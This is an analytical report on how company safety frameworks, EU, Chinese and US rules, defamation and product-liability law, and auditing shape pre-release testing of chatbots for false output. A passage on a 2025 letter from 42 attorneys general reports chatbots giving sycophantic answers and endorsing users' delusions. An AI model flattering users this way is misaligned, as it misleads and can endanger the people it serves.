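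If a model reaches the threshold, Google can still release it once safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. When deciding whether the risk is acceptable, Google may consider whether other companies' public models are equally capable and less well protected. This resembles OpenAI's clause, but Google doesn't attach OpenAI's conditions about announcing the change and staying more protective.

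Google calls the manipulation threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. Version 3.1 introduced a lower warning tier for risks that are significant but not severe, and Google created one for weapons of mass destruction but not for manipulation. A model that grew more manipulative would therefore face no extra requirements under the framework until it approached the severe threshold. The threshold has still led to tests, including the human study of Gemini 3 Pro.

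Anthropic tests its models for misinformation outside its main safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The tests, which use 600 election prompts and simulated influence operations, are part of its work on election safeguards and enforcing its usage rules. The policy has concentrated on dangers such as biological weapons and AI that automates AI research. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but said it didn't understand persuasion well enough to make commitments about it.

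Anthropic has published more about election misinformation than OpenAI has, although neither company's framework has a threshold for it. When a framework includes a risk, staff have a stronger reason to test for it and a rule to cite when the results are bad. A company can also test for a risk that its framework leaves out, for example because it is worried about an election, but it can then stop without announcing a change to the framework.

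### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

The EU AI Act doesn't specify which tests to run, so independent experts wrote a code of practice, which the EU published on July 10, 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is voluntary. A company that signs can follow the code to show that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't sign has to show this another way.

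The code's chapter on safety and security requires every developer of such a model to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. For each one, the developer studies how the harm could happen, tests the model, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It has to do this before the model enters the market and explain its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The report is due by launch, but a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and complete it up to 15 working days later. The developer doesn't need the AI Office's permission to launch.

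The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller, and the safety chapter may never apply to them because it covers only the most advanced models. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers aren't on the list, but the Act still binds any of them that offer a powerful enough model in the EU.

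The EU code has had a clearer effect on OpenAI's documents than on its testing. A year after dropping persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI listed harmful manipulation in a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the code and Californian law. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It seems unlikely that the company would have brought manipulation back in any form without the code.

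But the new document commits OpenAI to little testing. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but says it is still at an early stage with manipulation. It lists three tiers of cyberattack abilities, each with examples, but none for manipulation.

Google and OpenAI signed the same code, but Google recruited hundreds of people for an experiment, while OpenAI mostly relies on monitoring its users. The AI Office could decide that OpenAI's approach is too weak, since the code expects developers to use up-to-date model evaluations when they analyse a risk, or it could accept that the science is too immature to demand more. Until it decides, each company interprets for itself how much the duty to assess manipulation requires.

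The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. A 1% chance of that fine is an expected loss of €6 million, which is more than the cost of delaying a release by a week if each week of delay costs €5 million. The Commission would probably start with a much smaller fine.

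The Commission doesn't appear to have fined anyone over manipulation testing in the four months since then. That isn't surprising, since its first fine under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, came two years after it opened the case (€120 million against X, in December 2025). Some effects of enforcement would also be hidden from the public, because a developer that improves its tests after a private letter from the AI Office has no reason to publicise it.

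### How much misinformation counts as harmful manipulation

The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting what people believe or do, with large populations or important decision-makers as the targets. The methods include persuasion, deception and messages tailored to individuals. This definition fits a national influence operation much better than an honest mistake. The table applies the definition and Google's threshold to five cases.

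| Case | EU code | Google's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives the baker the wrong tax deadline | No | No |
| A chatbot tells a parent that the measles vaccine causes autism | Probably not, since nobody is trying to steer the parent | Probably not |
| A campaigner gets 300 false posts about Mill Road | Deceptive, but perhaps too small | Probably not |
| A government floods a country with false posts about election dates | Yes | Only if voters interact with the model |
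| Someone uses a chatbot to talk millions of people out of voting | Yes | Yes, if the harm is severe |

Google's threshold concerns changes that happen "over the course of interactions with the model", so it doesn't cover a voter who reads a false notice on Facebook and has never interacted with the model that wrote it. Google's usage rules may forbid such notices, but its framework doesn't test for them. The definition in OpenAI's legal document is broader on this point because it explicitly includes influence operations and election interference, although OpenAI has committed to less testing.

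The European code could still cover the measles case, because besides assessing the four named risks, a developer has to consider whether its model creates others, including risks to public health. The developer makes the first judgement about whether a false answer about vaccines is a large enough risk. According to Goldman and Kahn, some members of the European Parliament complained in 2025 that a draft of the code had made testing for disinformation and harm to democracy voluntary.

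A developer could therefore meet the code's requirements on harmful manipulation without measuring how often its model makes factual errors. The accuracy tests OpenAI publishes are probably a response to its customers more than to the AI Act.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act comes closer to ordinary misinformation, but it covers services rather than models. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year how their services could harm elections, public debate and public health, among other things. They must also do this before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. A false answer can count toward these risks even if nobody meant to deceive, because the assessment covers the service's effects.

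The law clearly applies to a chatbot that is part of a large platform or search engine. In 2024 the Commission asked Microsoft, Google and others how they were handling the risks of generative AI, including hallucinations. It then threatened to fine Microsoft for not handing over enough information about Bing's chatbot. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X that covers Grok, including whether X assessed the risks of Grok's features before adding them to its platform. Sexualised images were the main reason for the case, but a finding against X would also affect how other companies prepare to launch a chatbot that may give false answers about elections.

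It is less clear whether the law covers a chatbot with its own website. The law covers platforms that spread their users' content and search engines that look through websites, and a chatbot answering from its training does neither. One that searches the web is more like a search engine. OpenAI reported in 2025 that about 120 million people a month in the EU were using ChatGPT's search feature, well above the 45 million threshold for the law's special duties. But those duties begin only after the Commission formally designates a service, so a user could ask two chatbots the same tax question and be protected by the duties with only one of them.

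Even where the duty applies, the law requires a company to assess risk but doesn't prescribe a test. A company might ask its chatbot 5,000 questions about voting rules or describe its safeguards in a few pages. It has some reason to do more than the minimum, because independent auditors check compliance every year and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

### China's content assessments

China requires companies much more directly to test what a chatbot says. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered, so the requirement hasn't stopped Chinese companies from launching chatbots.

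A technical standard from February 2024 describes the tests. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, asks the model at least 1,000 of those questions, and checks that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. It also asks at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second.

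The Chinese standard's test is structured much like Anthropic's election test, which also pairs 300 harmful requests with 300 legitimate ones. They differ mainly in what counts as harmful. The standard's first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes incitement to overthrow the political system, damage to the country's image, and false and harmful information. A model could therefore lose marks for accurately describing the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, as well as for making up an earthquake.

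The limit on refusals stops a developer from passing the test by refusing every question about Chinese history or politics, but a model can meet the limit by giving the approved answer.

Some parts of the standard concern accuracy. For services such as medical information, the risks include answers that seriously contradict scientific common sense or mainstream understanding. A model that blamed autism on the measles vaccine would probably fail. A draft government rule from April 2023 would have required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee. The final, less strict version requires effective measures to make the content more accurate and reliable.

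China's system shows that a government can require content tests before release without shutting down its AI industry. It is much weaker evidence that such tests reduce misinformation, because a model may have a high pass rate either because it makes few false claims or because it avoids subjects the government dislikes, and the overall score doesn't show which.

### The United States

No federal law in the United States requires developers to test language models for misinformation before release. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give a government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major models before and after release. The institute concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

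Federal guidance on AI risk is also voluntary. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on generative AI that listed twelve risks, including false statements presented with confidence and damage to the reliability of public information. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its main risk framework. The administration presented this as a way to protect free speech.

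Removing the references to misinformation from NIST's documents wouldn't cancel any legal duty, since companies were always free to ignore NIST's advice. It could still reduce testing, because companies' risk staff often use the documents as a checklist. An employee who wants to spend a week testing election prompts has a weaker case if the government has removed misinformation from that checklist.

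State laws are binding but mostly concern disasters. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report their assessments of catastrophic risk by the time they release a new model. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving certain dangers, such as a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has a similar focus.

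California's financial threshold is hundreds of times lower than the one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, but false answers would still rarely count. If a chatbot gave a million businesses the wrong tax deadline and each paid a $200 late fee, the total would be $200 million, which is below the threshold. A $2 billion loss would exceed it, but the mistake still wouldn't involve any of the dangers that the law lists.

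California's approach addresses one weakness of company frameworks. A developer can still rewrite its framework, but it must publish and explain major changes within 30 days, and it can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own rules. These requirements would have made little difference to OpenAI's decision on persuasion, because OpenAI announced that change and gave its reasons. They would matter more to a company that skipped a promised test without disclosing it, although the maximum fine is less than the cost of a week's delay in the worked example.

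The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | Who can change it | Closest it comes to misinformation | Assessment before release | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | OpenAI | Nothing since April 2025 | For other risks | None |
| Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* | Google | Manipulation on a severe scale | For each new leading model | None |
| EU AI Act and code | EU institutions | Harmful manipulation | For the most powerful models | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
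| Digital Services Act | EU institutions | Effects on elections and public health | For critical features of very large services | 6% of turnover |
| China's rules | Chinese government | False information, along with banned political content | For public services that could influence opinion | Authorities can also block the service |
| California's law | State legislature | Nothing | For catastrophic risks | $1 million per violation |

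### The free-expression objection

Someone has to write the answer key for any official test of accuracy. Critics of mandatory tests fear that a government would use the key to punish answers it dislikes, as China's government does. A government can also be wrong in good faith. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the virus behind Covid-19 was man-made, and in May it stopped because the question no longer looked settled. A government that wrote a test for chatbots that spring might well have marked as false any answer that took the possibility seriously.

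An error in an official test would also do more damage than an error by one company. When Facebook removed the claim, people could still discuss it elsewhere. If every chatbot had to pass a test containing the same error, developers would train them all to give the same wrong answer.

American courts would probably block a law that required broad testing for misinformation. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and rejected the idea that the First Amendment generally does not protect false statements. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI content about elections. Both laws punished people for what they said. It is less clear how much protection a chatbot's answers have, but a company could argue that a testing requirement would let the government dictate what it may publish.

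A law could require developers to test for factual errors, describe their method and publish the results, without the government setting a pass mark or an official answer key. Buyers could then judge the results for themselves. This would avoid most of the danger of censorship, but perhaps not all of the legal difficulty. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social networks report how they dealt with categories such as disinformation and hate speech, ruling that it probably forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects. An error rate on tax questions is more plainly factual than a policy on hate speech, so a narrower law might survive a court challenge.

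Defenders of testing also point out that companies already decide what counts as true when they train and grade their models. They do this in private, and nobody elected them. This is a good argument for making companies publish their methods, but not for letting a government decide instead. Someone who distrusts one company's chatbot can use another's, whereas a national test would apply to all of them.

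On disputed questions, a test could penalise false certainty instead of the wrong opinion. A chatbot asked in early 2021 where the COVID-19 virus came from would have scored well by explaining what scientists knew and what they didn't. Someone would still have to decide which questions were disputed. That is easy for whether measles vaccines cause autism, because many large studies have found no link, but much harder for questions about a new disease. An independent panel could leave out any question on which its members disagreed and publish the rest after each test, so that outsiders could check them for bias. The panel would then need new questions for the next test.

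Any mandatory test should also count unnecessary refusals, as Anthropic's and China's tests do, or people could lose access to true statements about politics and medicine.

The objection is weakest for facts that an official record settles, such as the date of an election or the address of a polling station. The Supreme Court accepted in 2018 that states may ban messages meant to mislead voters about how to vote. A test with a few hundred questions about voting rules could use election offices' notices as its answer key, without taking a side on any policy or candidate. It would show whether a chatbot gives voters the correct polling place and date. It wouldn't stop the campaigner, who supplies the false claim about Mill Road's closure himself and asks the model only to write it up.

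## Making developers pay for false output

Instead of writing an accuracy test, a government can let people sue over false answers and leave developers to decide how much testing is worthwhile. In the worked example above, a developer that bears all of the harm tests for 4.6 weeks, while one that bears 20% stops after 1.4. Liability, the legal duty to compensate people for harm, raises the developer's share. How much it does so depends on the damages a developer can expect to pay:

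expected damages = people harmed × chance that each sues × chance of winning × average award

### Two invented cases

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a flour supplier's customers that she was convicted of fraud, and she loses $300,000 of business. If there is a 30% chance that she sues and a 40% chance that she then wins back the whole loss, the developer's expected damages are 0.3 × 0.4 × $300,000 = $36,000, or 12% of the harm. In a similar real case, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert after Google's AI search summary falsely identified him as a sex offender, according to the OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026).

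Suppose a chatbot gives a million voters the wrong election date, and 20,000 of them miss the vote. If a court valued each lost vote at $100, the harm would be $2 million. But hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $100. If two of the 20,000 sued, each with a 5% chance of winning, the expected damages would be 2 × 0.05 × $100 = $10.

Voters who miss an election because a language model gave them the wrong date may be unable to recover any money from its developer. Defamation law doesn't apply, because a wrong date damages nobody's reputation. Negligence law mostly compensates people for injuries, damaged property and lost money, and a lost vote is none of these. Voters could try to combine their claims in a class action, but each would have to show that they saw the answer, believed it and would otherwise have voted. Courts are reluctant to combine claims that depend so much on individual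 facts.

Making the developer pay would be even harder if the voters had read the false date in a campaigner's posts. They would first have to find out which model wrote the posts, and the developer could argue that the campaigner chose the lie. The legal scholar Jess Miers told the magazine Reason that it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards.

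### How much care the law expects

Under the negligence test, a company must take a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known version in a 1947 case. In the worked example, the first week of testing costs $5 million and prevents about $39 million of harm, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent. By the same reasoning, the developer must continue testing for up to 4.6 weeks.

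The main alternative is strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. The table shows how long the developer would test under each rule, assuming the harm costs it only what victims recover in court.

| Share of harm that victims recover | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 weeks | 1.4 weeks |
| 40% | 2.8 weeks | 4.6 weeks |
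| 100% | 4.6 weeks | 4.6 weeks |

The rules differ in the middle row because a developer that takes enough care pays no damages under negligence. Testing for 4.6 weeks costs $23.0 million and ends its liability, while testing for 2.8 weeks costs $23.9 million including damages. In this example, a developer under negligence law tests for the full 4.6 weeks as long as victims recover at least 37% of the harm. But people hurt by a carefully tested model get nothing, and a real court would have only a vague idea of how much testing was enough.

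The negligence test would also require some testing for the wrong election date, because writing a few hundred questions about voting rules might cost $10,000 and could prevent most of the $2 million harm. But a court will apply the negligence test only if someone sues.

### Defamation suits in the United States

Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation. A private person generally has to show that the publisher was at least negligent. A public figure must show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, counted only nine defamation claims over AI output in US courts by June 2026, although some disputes may have ended in private settlements.

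Mark Walters, a radio host, lost his case against OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist Fred Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and its answer falsely described Walters as accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Riehl established within 90 minutes that this was wrong. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, sets out the Georgia court's three reasons for ruling in OpenAI's favour:

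- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because OpenAI warned users about errors and Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what a more careful developer would have done, and did not rebut an expert who called OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors industry-leading.
- Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damages.

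The court also rejected the argument that releasing a chatbot known to hallucinate is negligent, because that would make developers liable for every error no matter how careful they had been.

The second reason encourages testing, because a developer that has measured and reduced its errors can prove that it took care, but the first lets the developer print a warning instead, which is much cheaper. As noted on Eric Goldman's blog, if warnings are enough to defeat these claims, there is no point in bringing them.

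Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has a stronger case against Google. Google's AI search summaries falsely said that the state's attorney general had sued the company. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that customers cancelled contracts and that the company tried and failed to correct the error with Google's tools. One of the lost contracts was worth $150,000, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). Wolf River claims to have lost $24.7 million in 2024 and has estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. It also appears to be a private figure under defamation law, so it would not need to prove actual malice.

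In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline to move it to federal court. That decision concerned only where the case should be heard, and no court appears to have ruled since on whether Google is liable.

The activist Robby Starbuck has sued two developers. He sued Meta in April 2025 after its chatbot falsely linked him to the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. The case settled four months later, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI. The settlement left no ruling for later courts to follow.

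Robert Starbuck's suit against Google, which is still going, concerns 22 statements from August to October 2025, including invented criminal convictions and accusations of sexual assault. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss it, explaining that at this stage Starbuck only has to show that he could possibly win (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams, 2026). Some of his evidence looks weak. To show that other people had seen false claims about him, he relied partly on output he got from Google's own AI, which put the number of users it had given false information at 2,843,917. A chatbot normally has no way to look up such a figure. Starbuck will eventually have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence.

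Starbuck's complaints to Google may be better evidence. He had complained publicly about its chatbot in December 2023 and February 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025. The first of the 22 statements came on August 14. Adams held that Google's failure to act on these warnings could help show that it knew its AI was producing falsehoods. Walters had no comparable evidence against OpenAI.

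A federal judge in Illinois let part of a similar case proceed in September 2026. James Keene, a former FBI operative, says that Google's search summaries described him as serving a life sentence for murder. Google argued that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from taking the summaries as fact, according to Law360's *Google* (2026). The judge found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene now alleges that Google apologised to him privately in 2025 but was still publishing false claims about him in late September 2026.

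German courts have been less receptive to disclaimers. In a preliminary ruling, a Munich court held Google directly responsible for summaries that linked two publishers to scams (UTS, 2026). Google had left the claims up after the publishers sent a formal demand, and it plans to appeal (ASIS International). By October 2026, a second German court had also treated AI answers as the platform's own speech, according to Forrester's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (2026).

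Suits like Starbuck's and Keene's mainly push developers to act on complaints, which is closer to monitoring than to pre-release testing. Developers can often do so without making their models more accurate. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write certain names, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had been to prison. Filtering Hood's name protects him but not, for example, a flour supplier who hasn't complained yet.

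### Immunity for other people's content

Section 230, a US law from 1996, generally prevents people from suing a website over what its users post. If it also covered model output, most of these claims would fail however careless the developer had been. The immunity doesn't apply to a company responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) explains.

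The case against immunity is that a chatbot writes its own sentences. Nobody had posted that Wolf River was being sued, so Google could not point to another author. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh says Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content.

The case for immunity is that a model responds to a user's request and draws on text that other people wrote. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, argue that an advertising tool with generative AI works the same way whether or not its user's purpose is lawful, so the platform should keep its immunity. A federal court in California did not accept this argument for Meta's advertising tools in *Bouck v. Meta* (2026). The case for immunity is probably strongest when a model quotes somebody else's post word for word. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) concludes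 that the more original the output, the greater the risk of losing protection.

No US appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 gives developers immunity for chatbot output. Courts have decided the early cases on other grounds, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), and Google did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the Delaware judge to dismiss Starbuck's suit. Congress could also settle the question, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked a 2023 bill to exclude generative AI from the immunity (Fortune, 2025).

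### Google withdraws Gemma from AI Studio

In October 2025 someone asked Gemma, one of Google's open-weight models, whether Senator Marsha Blackburn had been accused of rape. Fortune (2025) reports that the model made up an accusation involving a state trooper, and Blackburn said it also supplied links to fake news articles. She wrote to Google's chief executive, and on October 31 Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. According to VentureBeat, Google said that it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool and that non-developers had been asking it factual questions.

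This is one of the few cases in which a developer restricted a model because of false output, but Google only changed where people could use Gemma. Developers could still access it through their own software, and Google couldn't recall the copies that people had already downloaded. Senator Marsha Blackburn made this objection in a second letter, which her office quoted in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025). She also pointed out that Gemini, Google's main model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, and took this as proof that Google knew how to prevent the problem. One answer can't prove that, since Gemini is a larger model and Google could have corrected that particular answer. But a lawyer could use a systematic comparison to argue that a safer design was available.

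The restriction was also temporary. Google launched Gemma 4 on April 2, 2026, and The Next Web (2026) reports that two versions were available in AI Studio immediately. Google's launch post, *Gemma 4*, says that the models went through the same infrastructure security procedures as its proprietary ones. Those procedures don't measure how often a model invents crimes. Google may also have tested for that, but the episode offers no clear sign that the company changed its pre-release testing.

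The damages Google expected to pay probably had little influence on its response. Starbuck had been complaining about its chatbots for almost two years, while Blackburn, who had just questioned a Google representative at a Senate hearing, got a response within days.

### Attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

Public officials can sue when individual victims have no reason to. US states have consumer-protection laws against unfair or deceptive business practices, and their attorneys general can often seek a penalty for each violation without proving what each customer lost. A penalty of $10 for each of the million wrong election dates would come to $10 million, compared with $10 in expected damages from private suits. But a state would probably need to show that the developer had misled people about how reliable its chatbot was, because a wrong answer isn't automatically a deceptive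 practice.

Texas brought a case over accuracy claims against Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises hospital patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the state's attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. In a 2024 settlement, Pieces agreed to explain how it calculates any accuracy figures it advertises. Such cases encourage developers to test before they make claims, although developers can also avoid the legal risk by making none.

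In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The letter was mainly about mental health and violence, though that phrase could include false answers of every kind. PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025) lists the incidents behind the letter, including suicides, a murder and hospital stays for psychosis. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) describes the same concerns.

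Some of the demands would still help with misinformation. The attorneys general wanted companies to run safety tests, set up procedures for recalling a model, and let outsiders evaluate models before release, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025). They also wanted companies to keep decisions about safety separate from decisions about revenue, notify users who had seen misleading content, and confirm by January 16, 2026 that they would comply, 9to5Mac reported. A test for whether a chatbot endorses a user's delusions could also show whether it agrees with a parent who believes that vaccines cause autism. The letter imposed no new legal duty, but a company that ignored it would find it harder to claim that it hadn't known about the problem.

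The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Nothing public suggests that false answers are a focus of the investigation.

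### Product liability

A person who is physically hurt can argue that a chatbot is a defective product. A federal judge let claims based on a chatbot's design go ahead in 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about the chatbot's alleged harm to a minor. The law firm Quinn Emanuel expects claims like these to expose developers to more risk than claims that treat them as publishers. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit closer to misinformation, in which the pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

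The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes software, including AI systems, a product subject to strict liability. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, so it won't cover existing models unless their developers substantially modify them. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they don't use only for work. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or damaged reputations.

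| Harm from a false answer | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The baker pays a late fee | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| The flour supplier loses customers | No, for the same reason |
| A child catches measles after a chatbot misinforms a parent | Possibly, because the child is physically hurt |
| Voters miss an election | No |

Even the measles case is uncertain. The directive's introductory text says that information isn't a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a false answer about vaccines is like the column. The child's lawyers would reply that the fault lies in the software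 that produced the answer. Courts have not yet decided which view is right.

The directive also makes test results more important. A court can order a developer to disclose evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. In most cases a developer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence is unlikely to work if a standard accuracy test would have found the problem.

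### When test records become evidence

Liability can also discourage testing, because a record that a company knew about a flaw may be the best evidence against it. In 1978 a California jury saw crash tests in which Ford had found problems with the fuel tank of its Pinto car. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company rather than compensate the victim, but the judge cut this to $3.5 million. AI developers face similar accusations. *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, reports that after a Google executive called hallucinations a known issue, Blackburn accused the company of having known about Gemma's harmful falsehoods for years.

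How much a company gains from ignorance depends on the legal standard. It gains little under negligence law, because a court can decide that a careful company would have run the test. Under strict liability, knowledge doesn't affect ordinary damages, but it can lead to punitive ones. A company gains the most from ignorance under the actual-malice standard. The US Supreme Court held in 1968 that a publisher's failure to investigate does not by itself prove actual malice, though it held in 1989 that deliberately avoiding the truth can.

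General accuracy tests seem to pose a fairly small legal risk to developers so far. In Walters's case, knowing that ChatGPT sometimes made things up didn't make OpenAI liable, and its work on reducing errors helped its defence. OpenAI still publishes error rates. A test with more specific results would be riskier, such as one showing that a model invents criminal convictions for 2% of small-business owners.

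Suppose a developer could spend $1 million testing for that flaw. If it doesn't test, it expects to pay $10 million in damages. If it tests, it finds the flaw and learns that fixing it will cost either $2 million or $15 million, with equal probability. A fix would reduce the damages to $1 million. If the developer launched without fixing the flaw after finding it, a jury that saw the records would award $30 million. The table shows the developer's total cost if it makes the cheapest choice each time.

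| | No test | Test, with records open to the jury | Test, with records kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix costs $2 million | $10 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Fix costs $15 million | $10 million | $17 million | $11 million |
| Average | $10 million | $10.5 million | $7.5 million |

If the jury can see its test records, the developer doesn't test. One remedy is to keep those records out of court, as many US states do with hospitals' internal reviews of medical errors. The developer would then test, but it would fix the flaw only if the fix was cheap. If the fix cost $15 million, it would launch the model anyway, and the business owners would lose their best evidence.

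Another remedy is to increase the damages for developers that don't test. If juries considered it careless not to test and awarded $15 million instead of $10 million, the developer would do better to test even with its records open, and would fix the flaw at either price. A legal duty to test would have much the same effect.

Lawmakers could also protect developers that meet a testing standard, an arrangement called a safe harbour. If running the test and fixing the flaw removed all liability, the average cost would fall to $9.5 million, just low enough that the developer would test. Business owners harmed by the remaining errors would get nothing, so the standard would have to be demanding. The Walters court gave OpenAI similar protection when it credited the company's industry-leading efforts. According to Eric Goldman's blog, a company as large as OpenAI effectively sets the industry standard,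 so it will probably always meet it, while smaller developers may not.

None of these remedies helps voters who have no claim. For them, lawmakers could set a fixed payment that doesn't require proof of loss, as US law does with $500 for each illegal robocall. At that rate, the 20,000 people who missed the election could claim $10 million in total. A developer might respond by testing its chatbot's answers about voting, or it might stop the chatbot from answering questions on the subject, as Google did in 2024 when it restricted election questions in Gemini and referred people to its search engine.

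## Outside verification, insurance and purchasing rules

Lawsuits punish a developer only after its model has done harm. Buyers could reward careful testing earlier, but they usually can't tell a carefully tested model from a carelessly tested one. An outside auditor could help by issuing certificates. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained when a signal like this works, using job applicants as his example. A degree can show employers which applicants are able, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to earn. In the same way, buyers can learn something about a model from a certificate only if careless developers find it harder to get than careful ones do.

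### One model from test to contract

Suppose a small developer sells a model called Heron to an accounting-software company, which uses it to answer bakers' tax questions. If the developer tests Heron carefully and fixes the errors it finds, Heron gets 1% of the questions wrong, and customers' claims cost the accounting company $200,000 a year. If the developer is careless, Heron gets 4% wrong and the claims come to $800,000. An insurer that adds 25% to expected claims for costs and profit would charge $250,000 a year to cover the careful version and $1 million for the careless one. The accounting company would therefore pay up to $750,000 a year more for the careful version, provided the insurer knew which version it was covering.

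An auditor asks Heron a set of questions and certifies it if no more than 2% of the answers are wrong. Careful work costs the developer $300,000 a year, and each audit costs $100,000. The table shows the net gain from seeking a certificate if the developer can charge the full $750,000 for a certified model.

| Audit | Careful version passes | Careless version passes | Gain if careful | Gain if careless |
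|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, one attempt | Over 99% | Under 0.1% | $350,000 | −$100,000 |
| 50 questions, one attempt | 91% | 40% | $280,000 | $200,000 |
| 50 questions, up to three attempts | Over 99% | 78% | $340,000 | $390,000 |

If the audit uses 1,000 questions, a careless developer would almost certainly fail and lose the audit fee, so it doesn't apply for certification. With only 50 questions, a careless developer's model passes 40% of the time by luck. If the developer can try again with new questions, being careless becomes more profitable than being careful. The insurer would eventually notice that certified models were causing too many claims and withdraw the discount, so careful developers would have no reward either.

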